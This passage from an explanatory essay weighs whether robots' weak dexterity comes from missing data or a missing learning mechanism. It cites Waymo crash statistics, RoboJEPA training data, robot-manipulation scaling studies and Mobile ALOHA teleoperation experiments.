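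General language models can also control a body to some extent. Artificial Analysis gave several of them a simulated humanoid and ten tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This is evidence that skill with symbols has some use in the physical world, although a simulation leaves out much of the noise that LeCun's second step is about.

Driving is further along. Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities, although LeCun is right that no car has reached Level 5, which means driving anywhere a person could, in any conditions. In 2025, Waymo researchers reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over 56.7 million miles, though serious crashes are rare enough to make the exact figure uncertain. The cars use laser sensors and detailed maps, and can get advice from remote staff. They show that machines can match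 people at a demanding physical task within a limited area, but only with a lot of preparation. LeCun often notes that a teenager, by contrast, learns to drive in about 20 hours.

### Missing data or a missing mechanism

Robots have far less useful data than language models. People have put trillions of words online, but almost nobody has recorded the forces and finger movements of washing up. Only 6,692 of the 15,022 hours of video used for RoboJEPA showed robot activity with recorded actions. That is less than half the time a four-year-old has been awake. The largest RoboJEPA model also used only about a ten-thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated computing power.

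More computing power alone may not help RoboJEPA much. Zholus and colleagues estimate that its error is already close to the lowest it can reach with the current data and training method. Training it to predict further ahead lowered that limit, so the limit depends on the training method as well as the data.

Experiments that directly vary the data favour the missing-data explanation. Lin and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of robot tasks and found that performance in new places improved roughly as a power law with the number of places and objects in training. Extra demonstrations with the same objects soon stopped helping. Robots trained on varied data that four people collected in one afternoon succeeded about 90% of the time at two tasks in unfamiliar surroundings. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its smaller July model can adapt to a completely new robot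 with a few hours of data, so skills evidently carry over from one body to another.

Supporters of the missing-mechanism explanation can reply that children don't need so much data. In 2025 the start-up Generalist AI reported training a model on 270,000 hours of manipulation, about 17 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. If a child still handles unfamiliar toys better than a robot using that model, the amount of data isn't the only problem. This is the sample-efficiency argument again, though here a better sense of touch could also explain part of the child's advantage.

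Current evidence favours missing data as the explanation, because performance keeps improving as developers add varied experience and train models for the way robots will use them. That would change if performance stalled despite much more of both, and something like JEPA then improved it.

### Whether dexterity is a cognitive ability

Someone might object that tying a bag isn't a cognitive ability. Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skill out of their definition of AGI, and a person who becomes paralysed doesn't become less intelligent. On this view, robots dropping cups is an engineering problem that is irrelevant to both the difficulty claim and the mechanism claim.

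Much of dexterity happens in the brain. Someone tying a bag has to judge how the plastic will stretch, notice that it is slipping and change grip. As Moravec's paradox suggests, this is easy to overlook because people do it without effort. One way to test whether a robot is limited by its hands or its software is to let a person control it remotely. In 2024, Stanford researchers did this with Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled robot with two simple grippers, and their operators could cook and clean with it. The grippers were therefore good enough for many household jobs that robots still couldn't do reliably by themselves. If an operator could also screw in the bulb with Google DeepMind's robot hand, most of the failures at that task would come from the software. If the operator failed as often as the model does, better hands would help more than a new way of learning.
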